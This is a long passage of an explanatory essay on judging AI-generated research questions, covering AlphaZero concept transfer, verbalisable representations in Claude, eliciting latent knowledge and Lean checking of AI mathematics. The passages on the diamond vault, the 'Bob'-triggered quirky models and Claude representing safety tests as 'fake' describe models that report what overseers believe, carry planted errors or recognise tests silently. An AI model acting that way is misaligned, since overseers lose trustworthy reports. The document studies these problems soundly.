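Comparisons between methods should be safer. When two older OpenAI models judged some of the same questions, neither reversed the order of any methods, though in several comparisons they gave both methods zero. This shows only that AI judges agree about the order. The human raters saw a sample with a similar mix of labels from every system, so their ratings can't confirm that one method produces more answered questions than another.

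### Questions for the next four years

Testing a model's questions against future papers removes the problem of memory, because the model cannot have memorized papers that don't exist yet. On 17 August 2026, Mao froze 200 questions, 50 from each of four automatic methods, and published digital fingerprints of the files so that anyone can detect a later change. The questions come from 9,133 papers and will be scored against papers published from 2027 to 2030, which nobody may collect before 2031.

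If the earlier rates of 13% and 0% hold, one method will have six or seven refuted premises in 50 questions and direct prompting will have none. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, so 50 questions per method should be just enough. The labels are still the main weakness, and Mao allows for a second scoring with better labels.

In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast which questions would matter by compiling lists of "Grand Scientific Questions for 2026" in five fields. Six language models each proposed 100 questions from papers on prominent or fast-rising topics, then voted to narrow the 600 down to 100. Thirty graduate students and 70 AI agents reduced these to 30. Ten professors and 30 more AI agents chose the final ten, with each professor's vote counting seven times as much as an agent's. In AI, the field the researchers analysed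 most closely, the winning question was about systems that keep learning as their surroundings change.

The professors and the AI agents agreed less about future questions than about the breakthroughs of 2025. On a scale where 0 means identical voting patterns, the distance between them was 0.352 for questions and 0.209 for breakthroughs. Seven professors but no agents voted for a question about common standards for evaluating AI. The pattern may not be general, though, because the graduate students and their AI counterparts differed slightly more over breakthroughs (0.394) than over questions (0.370).

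Zhao and colleagues conclude from these results that AI can identify meaningful research questions. But the votes measure only how much people and models agree, and nobody has yet checked the questions against what scientists did in 2026. Because the chosen topics were already popular, the list was also unlikely to contain a question nobody was considering.

### Questions people were not about to ask

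Any measure based on later attention has the same limit. Suppose scientists would have reached a question on their own after $\tau$ years, and the testers check the next $\Delta$ years of literature. The question can score only if $\tau \le \Delta$, but $\tau$ is also the most time the machine could have saved them. A five-year backtest therefore credits only questions that would have put science at most five years ahead, and it counts a question that was 50 years early as ignored.

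Joseph Black asked how much heat ice absorbs as it melts without warming. If a machine had asked this after reading the chemistry books of the 1730s, a judge who checked the question against books from the next five years would have found nothing about it and failed it, because Black did not begin lecturing until 1757. The same judge would have given some credit to a vague question about the nature of heat.

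Mao accepts that a good question can go unanswered because the instrument it needs does not exist yet. One question about a planet orbiting the star TRAPPIST-1 had to wait for the James Webb Space Telescope. Mao's procedure includes a measure called lead time, under which a system would get credit for asking a question years before anyone else. Nobody has yet collected the dates needed to calculate it, and even lead time would apply only to questions that people eventually asked.

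The scientists in a backtest also never see the machine's questions. The test shows whether people reached the same questions without help, but some of the questions they didn't reach might have started a new line of research if someone had read them.

Attention also depends on who knows what. Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, predicted which materials would be reported to have certain useful electrical properties. Including data on which scientists had worked on which materials, and with whom, made the predictions about twice as precise. A material was more likely to get attention if people who knew about it also knew about the property, whether or not that material was the best candidate.

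The bias could get worse if developers train models to do well on these measures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models on plans reconstructed from published papers and scored them by how closely their proposals matched papers from the following year. The best model's score rose by 10.6%. Experts who compared its proposals with versions based on real papers preferred each about equally often, so the training did not produce obvious nonsense. Wang and colleagues call their score a surrogate, not a complete measure of quality. Still, a model trained to propose what researchers will do next year is poorly suited to proposing questions those researchers would miss.

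### Alternatives to attention

Sourati and Evans found a way to score hypotheses that people were unlikely to consider. They ranked materials by scientific plausibility and by distance from the scientists who might study them, and called the distant ones "alien". They judged these by calculating from physical theory how well each material might turn heat into electricity. The candidates remained promising until the researchers weighted the ranking almost entirely toward distance.

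This score doesn't depend on anyone's interest, but it requires a theory that already covers the question. Every hypothesis had the form "does this material have this property?", so people had supplied all the concepts. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) likewise describes the "alien" hypotheses as unfamiliar but understandable.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, applied the same approach to research on language models, where no theory can calculate the answers. They reduced 16,068 papers to combinations of 273 recurring ideas. One model estimated how coherent a new combination was, and another how likely any existing group of researchers was to think of it. They ranked combinations by

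$$F = (1-\beta)\,z_C + \beta\, z_U$$

where $z_C$ is coherence, $z_U$ is unavailability to researchers, both on a common scale, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

Using only data from before 2025, the method selected less than 1% of the possible combinations, and these appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the rate was at best 3.24 times chance. Separating coherence from availability is an improvement because a question no longer has to be popular to score well. But the check still counts only what people went on to publish, and the coherence model learned from published papers which ideas belong together. The fixed list of 273 ideas also excludes any question that needs a new concept.

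Mao would most like other researchers to adopt the rate of refuted premises. A question can't score well on this measure just by being fashionable, because someone has to find that an accepted claim was wrong. Black's question would have counted eventually, since answering it overturned the common opinion about melting. But the measure misses refutations that come after the test period, as well as good questions that don't challenge any established claim.

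A question is fruitful if its answer makes further work possible. Thomas Kuhn counted fruitfulness among the marks of a good theory. Joseph Black's distinction between heat and temperature, for example, let him measure the heat that boiling water absorbs. Citation counts measure attention, so a judge would have to trace which later results depended on the answer, and that could take decades.

Unification is quicker to check. An answer unifies if it explains several things that had seemed unrelated, as Black's distinction explained both why snow melts slowly and why mercury and water settle at an unexpected temperature. Testers could list known puzzles in a field, withhold some, and see whether the answer to a machine's question also explains those. The score should depend on predictions, not on how the question sounds, because Jiang's judge was too easily impressed by proposals for "unified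 approaches". Nobody can judge unification until someone has worked out an answer, because a theory may become simple only at the end, as Zahavy's example of general relativity suggests.

The fairest test would probably be an experiment in which some scientists receive machine-generated questions, others choose their own, and researchers compare what both groups have explained or overturned several years later. Si and colleagues came close to this design, but their reviewers judged short papers soon after the work was finished. Such an experiment would cost far more than a backtest, but it could show the value of a question that nobody was about to ask.

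The scientists would still have to understand the question well enough to work on it. One participant in the study by Si and colleagues found an idea too vague to carry out without inventing part of the method, and the researchers dropped that project. A question that relied on an unfamiliar concept might seem just as vague and be dropped too.

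## How a machine's concepts can be put into human terms

A machine's question may be vague, or it may only seem vague because it relies on an unfamiliar concept. One way to find out is to teach scientists the concept and see what they can do with it. Chess is a good place to try this because programs play far better than people and researchers can check whether a pupil has learned to find a program's moves.

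AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues could still read many human chess concepts from its activations, the numbers its neural network computes for each position. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

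### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network judges positions and suggests moves, and a search then explores how the game might continue. When AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another, Schut and colleagues assume that some concept usually explains the preference. They also assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights $v$, one for each activation. The weighted sum $v\cdot z$ then measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations $z$. To find a concept, they look for weights that score the preferred line at least as high as a rejected one at every step:

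$$\min_v\ \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the rejected line. Keeping the total size of the weights small makes most of them zero, which removes irrelevant activations. As written, the formula would allow every weight to be zero, so the version used in practice presumably requires some margin between the two lines.

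Suppose there were only three activations, with values $(2,1,0)$ on the preferred line and $(1,1,3)$ on the rejected one. The weights $(1,0,0)$ fit because 2 is more than 1, but $(0,0,-1)$ also fit because 0 is more than −3. Since a single comparison leaves many candidates, Schut and colleagues compared the preferred line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves. They also chose positions on which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed, since these were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late.

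Some of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas and others applied to just one position, so the researchers kept only those that another network could learn. For each vector, they found more positions, called prototypes, that satisfied the same inequalities. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of these prototypes, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

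For comparison, they trained other copies of the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copies that studied prototypes learned the concept faster. They also improved more when tested on random positions, so part of their advantage may have come from prototypes being better training material for chess in general.

A further filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found a set of basic directions $u_i$ that describe the activations in each. They then tried to rebuild every concept vector from $k$ of the human directions, and again from $k$ of AlphaZero's, and compared the errors:

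$$N_k=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

A vector passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every $k$. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 survived both filters. The score shows only that a concept is poorly represented in the games people play. Someone may still have thought of it, since a grandmaster could know an idea and rarely get the chance to use it.

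### Teaching four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held world championship titles of some kind. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

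| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%), with one player accounting for nearly half of the gain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the average gain much less certain than reported.

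The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. Some networks were trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to expect a surprising answer. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but note that players this strong already look for surprising moves. They call the study a proof of concept. To measure how much the particular concepts mattered, another group of strong players could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then take the same final test.

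In one of the puzzles, for example, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The only difference is that the black pawn has moved one square. This weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, counted as six together. If the pawn had not moved, the sacrifice would lose the game. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

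Chess players already have names for each part of this plan, such as provoking a weakness and sacrificing a piece, but the way the parts fitted together surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. If the gains are real, the players learned to find some of the moves even though nobody could say what the concept was. That may be enough for a player to notice something special about a position, but discussing it with a colleague would be harder without a name, or at least a shared set of examples.

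### New words and better teachers

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machines' concepts. They argue that existing words will often fail to describe these concepts because they differ from people's. Schut and colleagues similarly argue that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble an old one. According to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, a good new word should be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to convey something.

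Researchers have added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent these new words. One word controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes its answers more varied. This shows that a new word can precisely control a model's behaviour. However, people already had the concepts of length and variety, so these words conveyed human concepts to the model, and people learned no new concepts from it.

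Putting a machine's concept, such as the bishop manoeuvre, into human terms would mean naming it and teaching people to use the name correctly. The name alone would be of little use. Joseph Black's term "latent heat" was useful because he also showed people how to measure the heat it referred to.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model itself teach the user. Over a long conversation, it would keep track of what the user understands and adapt its explanations, while the user gradually learned how the model represents things. By contrast, the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's continuations but could not try their own moves and see how they failed. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future.

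Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation gives a less complete picture than examining the network directly, and that it is poorly suited to high-stakes cases where the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because each user's replies change the lesson. The research programme has not yet demonstrated that anyone has learned a new machine concept this way. The chess study suggests testing whether users can apply the concept to new cases after the conversation ends. Such a test is needed because a fluent teacher could easily make them think they understood when they didn't.

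### What a language model can put into words

A model that teaches by talking can directly explain only what it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated which representations meet that condition in Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's activations tend to make it say, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ of the network, they calculated how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at one point in a text affects the final layer at that point and afterwards. They then averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

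$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over texts picks out what the model is generally able to output and filters out effects peculiar to one text.

For example, the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared high on the list in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activation pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model had used "spider" to reach its original answer.

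These verbalisable representations account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, with about 25 words active at a typical moment, but they have a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced part of the item's representation with the corresponding part for another item. Replacing the verbalisable part, which made up 6 or 7% of the representation, moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

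The model also uses information that does not appear in this verbalisable part. To continue a text whose lines are roughly equal in length, it must keep track of line length. It did this well, but the lens showed no numbers, and altering the patterns for numbers did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same alteration changed the answer from 46 to 65. So a representation that is absent from the list may still be available if a user asks the right question, but this is little help to a user who lacks the concept needed to ask it.

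Most of the features in the other 90% seem to deal with grammar and other routine matters. More than nine tenths of the representation of even an ordinary concept falls outside the verbalisable part, so we shouldn't treat the 90% as a store of ideas that people have no words for. In its basic form, the lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, which comes from text people wrote. A concept without a word could at best show up as a scatter of related words, so we can't use the lens to count such concepts.

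The results suggest that words matter to the model as well as to its users. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active words at each point, the model still wrote fluently and classified text well. But in the strongest version of the test, its accuracy on questions that needed several steps fell almost to zero. A model might therefore react to a distinction automatically but be unable to reason about it, much as Boerhaave could read 120 degrees on a thermometer without seeing the question it raised. If so, coining a word for the distinction could help the model pose questions too. This is speculative, because a method that looks for words would miss any reasoning done without them.

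The study comes from the company that makes the models, but outsiders examined it early. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists known for their work on the theory of consciousness that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, during which the study's report changed partly in response to their queries. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether Claude is conscious.

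### The diamond in the vault

Even when people and a machine share a concept, it can be hard to know whether the machine's words express what it represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences and predicts what a camera inside will show. To predict well, it has to represent what is happening in the room, including things the camera can't see. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it. The system may represent the theft, but the video it predicts still shows the diamond.

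The owners therefore want a reporter, an added part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they can judge the answer themselves. Training could produce a translator, which answers according to what the system represents, or a simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Translator | Simulator | Owners' own judgement |
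|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it openly | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where the owners are fooled. If the owners leave out such cases because they can't judge them, both reporters answer every training question correctly, so their scores don't favour the translator. If the owners include some of these cases and mislabel them, so that a share $\varepsilon$ of all training cases has the wrong label, the translator disagrees with the owners on that share. A perfect simulator never disagrees with them, so training rewards the simulator.

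One remedy is for the owners to stage thefts and install extra sensors, so that they know the right answer even when the camera is wrong. This rules out a reporter that imitates someone watching the camera. But a reporter that imitates someone with access to all the sensors would still pass the test, and would give wrong answers when a thief fooled every sensor.

The owners could instead prefer the simplest reporter that fits the training cases. This might work if the system had one number for whether the diamond was present, because the translator would only have to read it. The difficulty is ontology mismatch, which means that the machine and its users represent the world with different concepts. The system might represent the room as a pattern of atoms, or through learned variables that no person has named. A translator would then have to work out which patterns count as a diamond in a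 vault. Predicting what a person would say could be simpler, particularly if the system already has a good model of people.

The heat example shows how a missing concept makes this worse. Suppose chemists in 1750 trained a reporter on a system that had learned to track quantities of heat, and asked it whether ice takes in much heat while it melts without getting warmer. A translator would answer that it does. The chemists would be sure that it takes in hardly any, so they would mark the translator wrong and the simulator right. They would not leave the question out as too hard, because it would look easy to them. Training on their judgements would therefore teach the reporter to give the wrong answer, and the chemists would not learn the fact that could have led them to Black's question.

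Christiano's talk *Eliciting latent knowledge* sets a more modest goal. He argues that people would solve much of the problem of making powerful AI safe to use if they could elicit what a model represents in straightforward cases, such as whether a diamond is in a vault, where there is little doubt about how to describe it to a human. Conveying a concept that is new to people is harder still.

### Progress on getting an honest report

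Researchers have made some progress with the straightforward cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes, which calculate a weighted sum of a model's activations much as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, could usually recover the right answer from the middle layers even when the model gave the wrong one. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, and the vault's owners have neither advantage in the cases that matter.

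Another approach is to find concepts without human labels, so that training does not directly reward the reporter for imitating human judgement. The AlphaZero study did this, and a LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, links it to the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should keep working as systems surpass people. They might, but a system that models people may represent both what is true and what a person would believe, and someone still has to determine which of the two a method has found.

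The Jacobian lens has a similar limitation. With it, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's activations during safety tests, which suggests that Claude represented the tests as artificial when it did not say so in its answers. This evidence is useful and does not come from training on anyone's judgement of the answer. But in the vault example, a list containing "diamond" would not show whether the system represented the diamond as present, stolen or merely visible on the screen. As of 2026, none of these methods reliably selects a translator in cases that people can't check.

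### What a successful translation shows

Chess avoids much of this difficulty because the pupil's moves provide a test. If a grandmaster learns a concept from examples and then uses it to find moves in new positions, it doesn't matter whether anyone trained AlphaZero to describe the concept honestly. Such a success would show that people had lacked the concept but could grasp it. The same is true of any concept that even one person learns, so successful teaching can never provide an example of cognitive closure.

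Failed teaching hasn't yet provided an example of a concept people can't learn. Scores fell on two of AlphaZero's concepts, but the players had only four new puzzles on each and limited time to study. We can't use the discarded vectors to count the concepts people can't learn, because the filter also removed familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position.

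## How to check an answer to a question one does not understand

The grandmasters could test AlphaZero's ideas at the board, but someone who gets an answer to an unfamiliar question may have no such test. Plato described this difficulty in the *Meno*. Socrates admits that he does not know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would know it was what he was looking for even if he came across it.

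### Replies to Meno

Plato replies that the soul learned everything before birth, so people who seem to learn are only remembering. Socrates demonstrates this with an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks what side would give a square with twice the area. The boy suggests four feet, which gives 16 square feet, and then three feet, which gives nine. Socrates then draws the diagonal, which divides the original square into two triangles of two square feet each. A square built on the diagonal contains four such triangles, or eight square feet, and the boy agrees that this is the answer.

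The boy couldn't find the right line himself, but he recognised it once Socrates had drawn it, because he understood "twice as large" and could count triangles. The demonstration therefore doesn't require memories from before birth.

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that Meno would be right if people could put all their knowledge into words. Since scientists do find good problems, he concluded that they must have a tacit foreknowledge of things not yet discovered. His example was the followers of Copernicus, who insisted for 140 years before Newton that the earth really goes round the sun. Polanyi's account may describe how discoverers feel, but people with mistaken hunches feel much the same. It is also little use to someone who receives a machine's answer without having had a hunch about the question.

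Herbert Simon replied to Polanyi in 1976 that no foreknowledge is necessary, because a person can have a test for a solution without having the solution. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows of an exception, but anyone can check a candidate. The number 28 is not an exception, because 28 = 5 + 23. If we checked every possible pair of primes for some even number and none added up to it, we would know that the number was an exception.

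Simon's reply answers Meno when the searcher can state the test, but a searcher who lacks the concept the question needs can't state it. A chemist in 1750 who wondered how much heat melting ice absorbs could only have used a thermometer, and its reading would have supported the wrong answer. Without Black's distinction, any check has to be indirect.

### Two balls that look the same

Cryptographers use a simple example of an indirect check. A colour-blind checker has two balls that seem identical to him. A second person, the prover, claims that one is red and the other green. They repeat the following steps:

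1. The checker holds up one ball in each hand.
2. He hides them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them.
3. He holds them up again and asks whether he swapped them.

A prover who can see the colours is always right. One who sees no difference can only guess, so the probability of passing 20 rounds is

$$2^{-20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. The checker doesn't need to see colour, because he knows what his hands did.

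He learns that the balls differ in some way the prover can detect, but not what the difference is or why anyone would care about it. A scratch or a difference in temperature would give the same result. In Morton's terms, he has good evidence that the prover has asking power he lacks, but he has gained none himself. He knew the correct reply to each question before he asked it. Cryptographers call such a procedure zero-knowledge and value it because it lets people prove they know a secret without revealing it, but this is a drawback for someone who hopes to learn a machine's concept.

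The prover doesn't have to be perfect. A prover who is right three times out of four would typically get 15 of 20 rounds right, and a guesser does at least that well about 2% of the time. Over 100 rounds, a guesser has less than one chance in a million of getting at least 75 right.

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had no known way to do. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, it would identify which was which about 97% of the time. The researchers checked its answers against medical records, so doctors could be confident that there was a visible difference, but they still had to find out what it was.

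The method also can't help someone who, like Boerhaave, sees a difference but not its importance.

### Interactive proofs

The two-ball procedure is a small example of an interactive proof, in which a checker with limited abilities questions a much more powerful prover. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai did so independently the same year. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson applied it to graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines.

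Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but they are not isomorphic because relabelling cannot join the triangles. To show that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can give the relabelling. Showing that none exists is harder, since 20 points allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings.

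To test a prover's claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, meaning that they differ in more than their labels, the checker secretly picks one of them, scrambles its labels at random and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If the graphs are isomorphic, the scrambled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover has to guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

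In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that a checker can verify the answers to many problems in a reasonable time by questioning a sufficiently powerful prover. Roughly, these include any problem that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory could solve, even if it needed an enormous amount of time.

This is encouraging for people who need to check a superhuman solver, but the checker in the graph example understands the question and lacks only the time to answer it, while the colour-blind checker lacks a concept the question depends on. Shamir's theorem covers the first case, because it assumes that both parties start with the same exact statement.

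### What a formal proof certifies

Mathematicians already rely on proofs that are too long for people to check. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* recounts what happened after Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that no arrangement of spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then organised a project to have a computer check every step, which took from 2003 to 2014.

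Many mathematicians now use Lean to check such answers. One part of the software translates a proof into a minimal logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing the business. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one program to check another isn't circular. Unlike a language model, the kernel follows fixed rules, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so the versions are unlikely to share a bug.

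Even so, the proof may establish the wrong statement. Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions to ask about any such claim. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The first question needs someone who understands the mathematics. Buzzard illustrates it with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\ge3$,

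$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n$$

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. At least nobody can prove it. A misstatement that makes a problem too easy, as with Erdős problem 124, is more dangerous because it can be proved without solving the intended problem.

Definitions can also contain mistakes. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the parts that define the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, since getting one group wrong would leave a gap in the list and probably make the theorem false. But a definition that was too loose would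 have made the theorem easier to prove.

A machine's new mathematical concept would enter a formal theorem in the same way, as a definition. With enough patience, people could correctly trace it back to familiar terms and still not see why anyone would want the concept.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores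 y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he is concerned that some errors in the rest could be serious.

Even when a manuscript comes with Lean code, the code may not cover its main claim. Buzzard counts 290 results with code and says that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily conclude that a computer had checked the conjecture.

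Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He understood the problem well but found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Some of the questions may not have come from people. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these problems itself, but without records of how the problems arose, this remains a suspicion. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, some of the manuscripts might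 contain the AI-originated questions that Tian and Narayanan could not find. The formal statements would then be harder to check, because there would be no human author's intention to compare them with.

### A certified theorem and an uncertified explanation

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, even when the flow starts smooth. It released a paper and a Lean proof, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two do not match.

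They first illustrate the problem with the claim that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for a Lean version. At $x=0$ this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is

$$x^3-x^2-x+1=(x-1)^2(x+1)$$

The chatbot used the correct one without telling the user. Lean certified that the claim was true, but the user's own argument was still wrong.

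OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has subtler mismatches with the Lean code. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument for why it is true.

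Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a claim about the worst possible cases. Buzzard finds that an expert can usually, though not always, compare a single statement with its formal version quite easily.

Mathematicians may also have wanted a theorem with no outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI's result allows a smooth outside force, which the official prize problem permits. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed that the equations can break down without one. When Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* appeared a few days later, nobody outside their team had reported checking the claim, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof needs.

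The same gap between having an answer and understanding it appeared with Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, the first half of another prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five physicists compared the statement in the Lean code with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

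### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-checked case is the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct on all four of Buzzard's questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels accepted the proof. Two of the checking programs have themselves been proved unable to accept a false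 proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so it is important that people and programs that did not depend on Claude agreed.

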